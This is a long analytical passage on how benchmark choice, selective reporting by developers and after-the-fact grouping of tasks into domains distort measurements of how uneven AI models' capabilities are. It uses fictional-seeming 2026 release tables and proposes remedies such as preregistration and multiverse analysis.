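Replacing a benchmark with one that ranks models identically can still reverse a trend in unevenness, because a rank correlation ignores the gaps between a model's scores. Suppose three generations of a model score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics. On one law benchmark they score 20, 40 and 60, so the gap between the two subjects falls from 40 points to 30. On another they score 50, 55 and 60, so the gap rises from 10 points to 30.

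Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a large effect of this kind in real data while studying how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI services had fallen. Zhu measured quality on a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Ten "anchor" benchmarks, which both older and newer models had taken, linked the scale across generations.

Six of the anchors behaved differently for older and newer models in a way that suggested their questions had leaked into training data. When Zhu refitted the scale without them, the ranking of the models barely changed (rank correlation 0.998). But the estimated fall in prices changed a lot under two of three methods for handling uncertainty in the capability estimates.

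| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | Annual fall in log price, all ten anchors | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Shrink uncertain estimates towards the average for models of similar age | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Draw random values from each estimate's range of uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

In the first row, a fall of 59% a year becomes a fall of 32% a year. Zhu specified only the third treatment in advance. Its difference of 0.17 has a 95% interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so it could be due to chance. Zhu does not know which treatment is right, but notes that the third tends to understate the link between capability and price.

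The formula for the index explains why the ranking was such a poor guide. Each month's change is

change in average log price − β · (change in average capability)

where β is the increase in log price that goes with one extra unit of capability. The first term was the same with and without the six anchors, a rise of 0.07 a year. The whole difference came from the second, which depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. A ranking contains no information about those distances.

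Measures of unevenness depend on distances in the same way, so Zhu's result shows that a high rank correlation between an old and a new suite is weak evidence that the spread within a model has stayed the same. The result concerns prices, however, and doesn't show that the spread would change by a similar amount. To check whether the spread has changed, one would have to calculate it on both suites.

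### Guessing on AA-Omniscience

A suite can also miss a weakness that has little effect on ordinary scores. In November 2026, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The same month, Artificial Analysis found that Astra guessed on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer correctly.

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge in 42 topics and lets models decline to answer. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so they score a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. The first answers 24% wrongly and declines 16%, while the second answers 4% wrongly and declines 36%. Most benchmarks would give them the same score, but someone relying on their answers would probably find the second far more trustworthy.

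Whether this counts as a major weakness depends on how the suite uses the result. The Artificial Analysis index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding guesses. If GPT-6.2 Astra reduced its guessing from 59% to 10%, its total would rise by only about 2.5 points, but in a capability profile with a separate domain for avoiding guesses, its score in that domain would rise from 41% to 90%.

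Such a domain would have its own problems. Artificial Analysis listed a different leader for each way of scoring the first version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, which subtracts points for wrong answers, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of guessing, at 1%. A model can achieve a very low rate by declining nearly every question it might get wrong, so the rate is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

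In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, and it warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The firm removed saturated and previously published questions, corrected others and added new ones. The 59% comes from version 1.1, while the rates reported in September, 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, come from the earlier version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Together, the three rates would suggest a large improvement followed by a small step back, but the step back may come from the change in questions. Only a test of both models on the same version could settle this.

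## The benchmarks developers choose to report

Independent testers decide which benchmarks go into an index, but the first scores for a new model are usually the ones its developer chooses to publish. A release page typically has a main table with benchmarks in the rows and competing models in the columns. A headline benchmark is one that appears in this table. Developers can run many more tests than they report, so their choice of benchmarks affects how uneven a model's capabilities appear.

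### What a release table contains

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, about a model released in November 2026, has a table of 14 benchmarks. Each has a domain label, such as "business workflows" or "agentic coding" (agentic tasks require a model to work through many steps with software tools). Eight of the 11 labels cover only one benchmark, so the table can't show how much scores vary within those domains. It compares Claude Fable 5.2 with two other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It has no GPT-6 Astra score for three benchmarks and no Gemini 4 Carbon score for seven.

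OpenAI published a much longer list for GPT-6 Astra in September, two months before GPT-6.2 Astra, with 40 rows in nine groups. In 13 rows, only OpenAI's models have scores. Nine rows come from tests that OpenAI describes as internal, which makes them hard for outsiders to check.

The same announcement opens with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. These three scores span 2 points, while the capability scores in the full tables span 62.9 points, from 37.1% on GeneBench Pro to 100%.

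Both companies report some benchmarks on which a competitor's model scores higher. GPT-6 Astra leads in 21 of the 27 rows that include a score for another company's model, ties in one and trails in five. It is 7.8 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam. In Anthropic's table, Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, the business workflow test.

A model can also lead its rivals on many benchmarks and still be uneven across them. Epoch AI describes how Google released Gemini 3 with a table showing it as state of the art on 19 diverse benchmarks. Anthropic similarly called Claude Fable 5 state of the art on "nearly all tested benchmarks". Such claims compare a model with its rivals on each benchmark, but don't show how much its own scores vary between benchmarks. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra on both the Remote Labor Index (knowledge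 work) and OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer), but scores 41.3% on the first and 89.3% on the second.

### Coverage by domain

The table below sorts the rows of both releases into a shared set of domains. Some placements are debatable. For example, OpenAI puts the web search test BrowseComp under "Professional", but it appears here under web search.

| Domain | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
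| Coding | 2 | 6 |
| Office and professional work | 3 | 5 |
| Computer use | 1 | 3 |
| Web search | 1 | 1 |
| Science and medicine | 2 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 5 |
| Academic questions | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 1 |
| Abstract puzzles | 0 | 3 |
| Long documents | 0 | 2 |
| Reading charts | 1 | 0 |
| Robotics | 1 | 0 |
| Alignment | 0 | 6 |
| General index | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 40 |

Only AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench-Science and Humanity's Last Exam with tools appear in both releases in the same version. OSWorld and the coding benchmark FrontierCode appear in both, but in different versions. The other nine benchmarks in Anthropic's table do not appear in OpenAI's. Neither release has a separate score for law, translation, creative writing or speech.

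Developers use different labels even for the benchmarks they share. Anthropic labels Terminal-Bench-Science "agentic scientific research", while OpenAI labels it "Academic". OpenAI's academic group also includes FrontierMath, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-6 Astra's scores in that group range from 57.2% to 97.6%.

A test can also cover less than its familiar name suggests. OpenAI's alignment group includes an internal hallucination test, on which GPT-6 Astra's rate is 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This appears to be the test OpenAI describes as measuring false claims about the model's own abilities. It does not test factual knowledge, as AA-Omniscience does. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51%.

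With so little overlap, the spread in one company's table is not comparable with the spread in another's. Across the 14 benchmarks in Anthropic's table, the standard deviation for Claude Fable 5.2 is 14.3 points. Across the 32 capability benchmarks in OpenAI's, the figure for GPT-6 Astra is 21.5, which makes it look far more uneven. But Anthropic's table has seven benchmarks with scores for all three companies, and on those the standard deviations are 12.9 for Claude Fable 5.2, 13.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 12.0 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Most of the apparent difference comes from the choice of rows. (These are raw percentages, not adjusted for the difficulty of the tests.)

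### Two successive Claude releases

The table in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the previous release in the series, had seven benchmarks. In the later table, Anthropic kept three of them and replaced a fourth, OSWorld, with a newer version. It dropped Terminal-Bench 4.0, GDPval-AA and CursorBench (a coding test), and added ten others, including two on cybersecurity and one each on robotics, protein design and reading charts.

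Anthropic included Claude Fable 5.1 in the later table, which makes it possible to compare the two generations in three ways.

| Benchmarks used | SD, Fable 5.1 | SD, Fable 5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own release table | 15.3 | 14.3 | −1.0 |
| The three benchmarks in both tables | 14.1 | 10.8 | −3.3 |
| All 14 benchmarks in the later table | 20.0 | 14.3 | −5.7 |

(The first row leaves out GDPval-AA, which has no percentage score.)

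The newer model is more even in every row, but comparing each model's own release table shows less than a fifth of the change seen on the 14 common benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 looked more even at launch because its table left out some of its weakest results, including 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index and 27.6% on the robotics benchmark. Anthropic added both benchmarks later.

A developer could exaggerate progress by adding the benchmarks on which a new model improved most, but there is no clear sign of that here. The average gain from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is 17.0 points on the ten new benchmarks and 16.9 on the three that appear in both tables. The release pages don't show whether the three dropped benchmarks would have made 5.2 look less impressive, but Artificial Analysis still tests models on one of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0, so dropping it hides little.

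The scoring rule also matters. Anthropic gave two OSWorld 2.0 scores for Claude Fable 5.1: 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks counted. Among the six benchmarks with percentage scores, computer use is the model's best result with partial credit and its second worst without it. The later table gives only the partial-credit score. It also gives only the score with tools for Humanity's Last Exam, although the earlier table also included the lower score without tools.

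### How omissions change the spread

Leaving out either a weak domain or a very strong one usually makes a model look more even. GPT-6 Astra's release can illustrate both cases. OpenAI sorts the scores into eight capability groups, not counting alignment. Averaging the percentages within each group gives 52.5% for science and health, the lowest, and near-maximum scores of 97.8% for abstract reasoning and 98.2% for long context.

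| Groups included | Between-domain SD |
|---|---|
| All eight | 15.0 |
| Without science and health | 13.1 |
| Without abstract reasoning and long context | 8.6 |

A developer might reasonably drop tests that its model has nearly solved, but this last omission reduces the measured unevenness much more than leaving out the weakest group would.

Reporting several benchmarks from a model's specialty can increase measured unevenness if each benchmark counts equally. Suppose a model scores 85 on every coding benchmark and 60 on everything else. In a table of ten benchmarks, the standard deviation is 7.5 points if one of them tests coding and 12.5 if five do. Grouping the coding benchmarks into one domain before calculating the standard deviation would remove this effect.

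Reporting several benchmarks can also reveal weaknesses within a specialty. OpenAI reports five cybersecurity benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra. The model's highest score was 100%, on ExploitBench, and its lowest was 39.0%, on a new version of that benchmark. OpenAI built the new version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026 because earlier exposure to the older flaws might have raised scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell further between the two versions, from 78.5% to 5.5%. Exposure may explain these drops, but the newer flaws may instead be harder to exploit. If OpenAI had reported only ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity score would have been 100% instead of an average of 71.0%.

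### Profiles that combine several settings or models

A release table may combine results that no user can get from a single setting. OpenAI reports the highest score each model achieved at any level of reasoning effort. Anthropic generally uses the highest effort available, but Claude Fable 5.2's FrontierCode score comes from the "xhigh" setting and its Remote Labor Index score from "high".

Picking the best of several noisy results also inflates scores. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science and plots results at five effort levels. If a model were equally good at all five and each result had a standard error of 4 points, the best of the five would overstate its accuracy by about 4.7 points on average. More effort usually improves results, so the real inflation is probably smaller. It also varies between benchmarks, because noisier tests inflate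 the best score more.

Safeguards can also make a model perform worse than its reported scores suggest. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to approved users. The cybersecurity and protein design scores in the Fable 5.2 table are from Mythos 5.2. Anthropic labels them clearly, but someone using Fable for those tasks should expect worse results because its safeguards send many such requests to less capable models.

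Some of the scores reported for Fable 5.1 include work by other models. When safeguards blocked a cybersecurity task, Claude Opus 4.8 usually completed it, and Claude Opus 5 took over blocked biology tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, blocked tasks scored zero instead. The safeguards may explain why Fable 5.1 scored lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (55.8% versus 60.9%). The combined result may be what matters to a user of the product, but it isn't a clean measure of one model's abilities.

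Combining results from different models without disclosing it is a more serious problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Reporting only the better of two model variants' scores on each benchmark can make uneven models look even. Suppose one variant scores 90 in coding and 60 in conversation, and another scores 60 in coding and 90 in conversation. Each has a gap of 30 points, but a table of the better scores would show 90 in both domains, which neither variant achieves.

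*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers could test several private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and publish only the best result, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score among them would exceed their true level by about two standard errors on average. That would inflate the score for conversation relative to domains where the developer tested only one variant.

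### Reasons for choosing a benchmark

Developers often have good reasons to leave out a benchmark. For example, it may not suit the product. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 for difficult technical work and recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. A table full of coding, science and computer-use benchmarks helps the customers Anthropic has in mind, but is less useful to someone who wants a complete capability profile.

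The time and work that some benchmarks require also limit what developers report. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and that GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. To test protein design, Anthropic had outside organisations make and check Claude Mythos 5.1's designs in the laboratory, which may explain why the protein design row has no scores for other companies' models.

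A developer may also leave a score blank to avoid an unfair comparison. In the Fable 5.1 table, Anthropic left out competitors' OSWorld scores because the task files had changed since those companies published their results. Some benchmarks no longer separate the leading models. On GPQA, the six models in OpenAI's table score within 3.4 points of one another. OpenAI still reports GPQA, but neither Anthropic table includes it.

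Developers also have commercial motives when they choose which benchmarks to report. Branford and Kraft describe benchmarks as a marketing tool because customers use the scores to choose between models. They also point to FrontierMath, which Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. The two organisations kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a strong FrontierMath result, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

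Branford and Kraft go too far when they say that such behaviour invalidates the whole idea of AI evaluation. They present no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% on a later version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, so a company can score well without having paid for the benchmark. But funding the benchmark gave OpenAI influence over which mathematics tests existed, as well as over which ones it reported.

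### Audits of release reports

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used release tables to find benchmarks that several developers rely on. They collected every benchmark in the main capability tables of five releases: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. They merged different names and versions of the same benchmark, then kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least two releases. Finally, they removed remaining duplicates and benchmarks outside the scope of their audit.

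The study looked for faulty tasks and did not test whether developers report selectively. It treats a benchmark chosen independently by several developers as important evidence of capability. These choices may not be fully independent, however, because a developer that wants to compare its model with a rival's has to use some of the same benchmarks.

A rule that keeps only benchmarks reported in at least two releases also removes specialized domains. If we apply it to the tables for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and count different versions of a benchmark as one, five benchmarks remain: AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench-Science, Humanity's Last Exam, OSWorld and FrontierCode. Mathematics, robotics, cybersecurity, abstract puzzles and long documents disappear. The rule would be less severe with five releases, but it would still favour domains in which several companies compete.

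Wang, Bianchi and colleagues added benchmarks from a major conference to the resulting list, for a total of 168. They had an AI agent examine 34,285 tasks for problems such as unclear instructions, missing software and wrong answer keys. It found major problems in 25.7% of them. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. Like those in MMLU's virology questions, these faults may make AI systems look weaker in some domains than they are.

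Faulty questions could affect the academic scores in OpenAI's table. The agent found major problems in 5 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions (3%) and in 137 of the 500 it checked from Humanity's Last Exam (27%), so some of GPT-6 Astra's 38.8-point gap between the two benchmarks may come from such questions. These rates are uncertain because, in checks on three other benchmarks, only 41% to 58% of the agent's findings exactly matched a problem on an existing list, though at least one of those lists was incomplete.

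Desai and colleagues looked for their 56 benchmarks in 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Eight releases used MMLU or MMLU-Pro. Only three used BBQ-accuracy, which tracks reasoning more closely than the other bias tests do. It was the only bias benchmark for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one other. The remaining eight releases used none of the bias benchmarks in the sample.

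Most of these releases reported no bias test from the list, so it is slightly misleading to say that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias test developers report. A capability profile drawn from these releases would have no bias score or, in most of the other cases, a score from one questionable benchmark. The main tables for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra don't include a bias benchmark either, although developers also publish safety results in longer documents called system cards.

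### Reported and unreported benchmarks

If developers select or train for the benchmarks they report, models should do better on those than on others. Ho and colleagues tested this with the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers had publicly reported a score on it at least once. The eight were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. (Google DeepMind also funded the research.)

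Unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards. This left nine reported benchmarks, and they also included the ten unreported ones with the most results. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each set.

The two estimates need a common scale, because a capability score has no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues therefore put one benchmark, the anchor, in both sets, and repeated the calculation with different anchors. On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. They describe this as a sixth of a year of progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units a year, it is closer to a fifth, or about two and a half months.

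The difference could be due to chance. In 100 random splits of the benchmarks for each anchor, differences as large as the real one were fairly common. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the result is not statistically significant.

This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect on average scores, but much weaker evidence that there is no effect. If the differences from random splits roughly follow a normal distribution, the real difference would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.26 units to be significant at the usual 5% level. An advantage worth four months of progress could easily have gone undetected.

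The definition of a reported benchmark used by Ho and colleagues can also hide selective reporting. Suppose developer A's model scores 90 on benchmark X and 70 on Y, developer B's scores 70 on X and 90 on Y, and both score 80 on Z. Each developer publishes only its model's highest score. X and Y then both count as reported, and each model averages 80 on them, the same as on Z. The test would find no difference between reported and unreported benchmarks, even though each developer had chosen the benchmark on which its model scored highest. A better test would classify benchmarks separately for each developer or each release.

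The comparison also measures average capability, not how much scores vary across benchmarks. A model could score 60 on each of four reported benchmarks and 30, 50, 70 and 90 on four unreported ones. The average is 60 in both sets, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 22.4 in the second. The result from Ho and colleagues could therefore hold even if release tables make models look much more or much less even than they are.

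Their full list gives some reason to suspect a difference. Of its 41 benchmarks, 26 count as reported, including all four that are purely mathematical. The 15 unreported ones include tests of creative writing, video games, visual physics and working out where a photograph was taken. Developers may have had no interest in these tasks, or may have withheld poor results. Comparing each model's spread on the two sets, using benchmarks of similar difficulty, would show whether the omissions affect measured unevenness.

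## Defining domains after seeing the scores, and how to prevent it

A developer usually knows a model's scores before it decides which benchmarks to publish. Anyone who analyses published scores can likewise look at them before defining the domains. Putting the tasks a model passes in one domain and the tasks it fails in another guarantees a large gap between the domains' scores. If each domain instead mixes tasks it passes and tasks it fails, the gap can vanish, as it did in the earlier example with six scores.

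### Circular groupings

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis, where researchers use the same data to choose what to compare and then to make the comparison. In one of their examples, a treatment has no significant overall effect on a population of neurons. The researchers then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the groups respond differently. Such a difference can arise without any treatment effect, because neurons with unusually low readings the first time tend to have more ordinary ones the second time.

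The same thing can happen with benchmark scores. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten tasks, and it answers 100 questions per task. Each score then has a standard error of 4 points. If we sort the tasks by score and compare the best five with the worst five, the average gap is about 6 points, even though the model is equally good at all ten. If an equally accurate successor then answers new questions on the same tasks, the average gap between the same two groups is zero, so the successor wrongly appears more even.

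With many variables to choose from, chance can produce much stronger results. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* describes a simulation with two groups of 80 samples and 20,000 random measurements per sample. The measurements were unrelated to the groups, so no method could really tell the groups apart with more than 50% accuracy. The classifier's accuracy was 91% when the researchers used all the data to pick the most promising measurements, and between 45% and 56% when they used only the training data to pick them.

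An analyst can apply the same remedy to benchmarks by using half the questions to define the domains and the other half to measure the gap. This removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't show that the domains are labeled correctly. If a model really scores 90% in algebra and 40% in planning, the gap will reappear with new questions, whether or not it is right to call algebra "knowledge" and planning "reasoning". Testing those labels requires new tasks, sorted by someone who doesn't know how the model does on them.

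### Sixteen defensible groupings

Ten tasks can be grouped into domains in 115,975 ways. Most of these groupings would look absurd, but an analyst needs only a few tasks that could reasonably go in either of two domains to change the measured unevenness. Suppose a model has these ten scores.

| Domain | Tasks and scores |
|---|---|
| Clearly reasoning | Competition mathematics 92, logic puzzles 74, route planning 50 |
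| Clearly knowledge | History 86, geography 80, film trivia 62 |
| Could be either | Physics problems 88, medical diagnosis 76, contract questions 58, everyday situations 44 |

The four ambiguous tasks allow 2⁴ = 16 groupings. If physics and medicine count as reasoning and the other two as knowledge, the model averages 76 in reasoning and 66 in knowledge, so reasoning leads by 10 points. If we swap these assignments, reasoning trails by 14.8 points. Someone could defend either grouping in good faith, and readers who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

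### Redefining "reasoning" and "common sense"

Analysts can also change which tasks a domain includes from one model generation to the next. Suppose "reasoning" consists of four tasks on which the first generation scores 70, 50, 30 and 10 and the second scores 95, 90, 50 and 15. Both generations score 90 in knowledge. If reasoning is the average of all four tasks, the gap between knowledge and reasoning is 50 points for the first generation and 27.5 for the second. If analysts stop counting the two highest-scoring tasks as reasoning for the second generation, its gap is 57.5 points.

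| Tasks that count as reasoning for the second generation | Reasoning score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| Only the two it has not mastered | 32.5 | 57.5 |
| All except the one it fails worst | 78.3 | 11.7 |

Someone who expects unevenness to last might argue that the two mastered tasks only required memorised methods, so true reasoning is as weak as before. Someone who expects it to fade might reply that the task with a score of 15 tests eyesight and never belonged in the domain. Either could be right about a particular task, but it is a problem if they look for such arguments only after an unwelcome result.

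"Common sense" is even easier to adjust, because it has no agreed boundary. When a model correctly predicts that a dropped glass will break, a critic can call this textbook physics and reserve "common sense" for the questions that models still miss, while a supporter can dismiss those questions as tricks. If the critic does this after every success, "common sense" comes to mean whatever models can't do. No result could then count against the critic's view, or against the view of a supporter who dismisses every failure.

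### Researchers' degrees of freedom

Psychologists have long studied this flexibility as "researcher degrees of freedom", the many reasonable choices a researcher makes about what to measure, exclude and report. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes it as a major cause of psychology's replication crisis. In one large replication project, 97% of the original studies reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications.

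Vaccaro shows how much such choices can change a result in AI research. The experiment tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, across 2,430 combinations of model family, prompt, question and other settings. Some combinations produced strong anchoring, some none, and some a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could even pick three models that all showed anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

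In Vaccaro's view, ordinary benchmarking leaves less room for this because the questions and scoring rules are fixed. That is true of a single benchmark score, but a capability profile also depends on how the scores are grouped into domains. Anyone with a table of scores can try another grouping in seconds, without running the model again.

Forecasting researchers have measured how the choice of datasets changes a study's conclusion. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets (its table lists 14), then checked how each method would rank if a paper reported only a few datasets, chosen to favour that method.

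| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | – | 77% |

Roque and colleagues say published studies typically use four datasets. Depending on which four a researcher chose, any of six of the 13 methods could look like the best one. A method called TCN ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet a paper that selected its datasets could report TCN as the winner on as many as six. These figures don't measure how often researchers select datasets this way.

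*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a more extreme example. It introduces a deliberately bad method for comparing time series, which ignores the first quarter of each series. The method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets reported, because those datasets were selected to produce that result. Results from the full archive confirmed that the method was a bad idea.

These studies examine rankings of methods, not the spread of one model's scores. But an analyst measuring that spread has at least as much freedom if they can choose both the benchmarks and the domains.

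### Fixing the taxonomy before the test

The most direct safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a capability profile, the plan would list the domains, the benchmarks in each, the weights and the measure of spread. Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many versions the researchers tried beforehand, since they could otherwise try many and register only the one that worked.

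A plan can include rules for changing the study. Vaccaro gives the example of switching to harder backup questions if accuracy in a pilot test exceeds 90%. Such a rule would suit benchmarks that models quickly master, as long as the researchers choose the backup questions in advance.

Language models make preregistration especially difficult because researchers can test an existing model privately before registering anything. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose committing to a plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days (about half the time).

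Thomas and colleagues tested 20 models with 11 combinations of prompts and settings and looked for combinations that gave a false result. The false result did not recur with the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first question and 72.7% on the second. In a preregistered test, it did not recur in six of seven cases.

The figure for the calorie question probably overstates the benefit, because much of the apparent protection may be chance. Thomas and colleagues counted a result as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, but they used only 100 pairs of days. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% in about 31% of tests, and its successor would fail to repeat the result 69% of the time.

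Waiting for a new model may also protect less against a biased taxonomy than against a biased prompt. Successive models from one developer tend to have similar strengths, so domains drawn around one model's weaknesses will often fit the next. Using models from several developers should help. Thomas and colleagues likewise found strong protection when the next model could come from several developers, but protection could fall to about 50% with only one developer.

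Preregistration has other drawbacks. It takes planning, and researchers may have to report an analysis that they now consider poor. A taxonomy chosen in advance can also still be a bad one. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that a preregistered study still follows only one of many possible paths, so it can't show how much the result depends on that choice.

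### Reporting many groupings at once

Multiverse analysis, a procedure from psychology, addresses that last weakness. As *One Model Many Scores* (2023) describes it, researchers list every decision in an analysis and the reasonable options for each, run the analysis with every combination, and report all the results. A related method, specification-curve analysis, uses the same combinations to assess how strong an effect is overall.

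For the ten tasks above, the multiverse has 16 results. Reasoning leads in six and trails in ten, and the median result is a deficit of 2.4 points. This is a much weaker finding than either a lead of 10 points or a deficit of 14.8 points.

A multiverse can also show which decision matters most. In the example, it is the choice of domain for everyday situations, the task with the lowest score. Reasoning trails in all eight groupings that count this task as reasoning and leads in six of the eight that don't. The first step in judging whether the model is worse at reasoning is therefore to establish what that task measures. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) reports a similar result for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Claims about which optimizer is better depended heavily on the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of each adjustment.

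The method takes little work when the scores already exist, but researchers still have to decide which groupings are reasonable. Adding ten slight variations of one grouping would shift the median towards it, and "six out of 16" is not a probability. Researchers should also avoid pooling answers to different questions. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to social science, keeps the results of two kinds of regression separate because they estimate different quantities. For the same reason, a spread that weights domains equally and one that weights them by use belong in separate multiverses.

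Vaccaro suggests preregistering the multiverse itself, including the rule for combining its results. This would prevent researchers from dropping inconvenient groupings later, though not from leaving them out at the start.

### Comparing with random groupings

Another check is to test whether the named domains separate the scores better than random groupings do. The ten tasks can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and 23 of these (18%) give a gap of at least 14.8 points, the largest gap among the 16 defensible groupings. Even that gap is therefore not unusual. Hardy and colleagues used a similar control when they shuffled questions among benchmarks.

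Comparing the chosen domains with random groupings doesn't detect circularity. If we sort the ten tasks by score and call the top five "knowledge" and the bottom five "reasoning", the gap is 26.8 points, more than any other split into fives can produce. This grouping would pass the test even though it was defined by the scores. The comparison is therefore informative only if the analyst chose the domains without using the scores.

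### Leaving out one domain at a time

Removing each domain in turn is a simple way to check whether a conclusion depends on a single one. The ten-domain profiles by Hendrycks and colleagues provide an example. With all ten domains included, the standard deviation is 4.5 points higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.

| Domain left out | Change in standard deviation, GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| None | +4.5 |
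| General knowledge | +9.6 |
| Auditory processing | +6.3 |
| Speed | +3.3 |
| Mathematics | +1.4 |
| Long-term memory storage | −0.4 |

For the five domains not shown, the change is between +3.5 and +6.0 points. GPT-5 is more uneven in nine of the ten cases, but the difference disappears without memory storage. GPT-5 therefore seems to have become more uneven mainly because it still can't store memories while most of its other abilities have improved.

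Leaving out one domain at a time can miss a problem that involves several domains. GPT-5 looks far more even than GPT-4 when only knowledge, literacy, mathematics and reasoning are included, but this check always keeps nine of the ten domains, so it never reaches those four. If two domains measure nearly the same weakness, removing either one changes little because the other remains. The check also can't test the effect of a domain that nobody included.

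A stricter check is to remove the most favourable tests, as Oh did with public leaderboards. Oh also recommends matching wording to the evidence, for example writing that a model "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of calling it state of the art. Similarly, "more even across these ten domains" is safer than "smoother".

### Shared benchmarks and item-level scores

When a suite changes between model generations, analysts can at least calculate the spread on the benchmarks that both models took. It is better to also run the older model on the new tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.1, but this costs money and requires the old model to remain available.

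Shared benchmarks can also bias the comparison, because they tend to be older ones on which the newer model scores near the maximum, making its capabilities look more even. Linking several generations is harder still. Suppose the spread in scores falls by 5 points between the first and second generations on a set of coding tests, then rises by 3 between the second and third on a set of office tasks. Adding the two changes gives −2, which doesn't describe the change from the first generation to the third on either set.

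Publishing the result for every item lets other people try their own groupings, find faulty questions and calculate the sampling noise. The main risk is that questions published with the results can leak into training data. A tester can reduce this risk by publishing each item's result and subject labels without its text, but outsiders then have to trust the labels.

Open data also doesn't show how many groupings an author tried. Vaccaro makes this point about sharing code, which lets others reproduce the final analysis but doesn't reveal earlier attempts. Item-level scores may even make the problem worse, since they let any reader search for a striking grouping. They work best with a taxonomy published in advance.

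### Measuring jumps without named domains

Most of these problems come from drawing boundaries between domains, so one could try to measure unevenness without them. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) do this for strategic games in *GENSTRAT*. Their software generates new two-player card games with betting, and they had 12 language models play one another in 50 of these games, over 40,412 matches.

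Instead of sorting the games into types, they measured five features of each by simulating play with simple programs:

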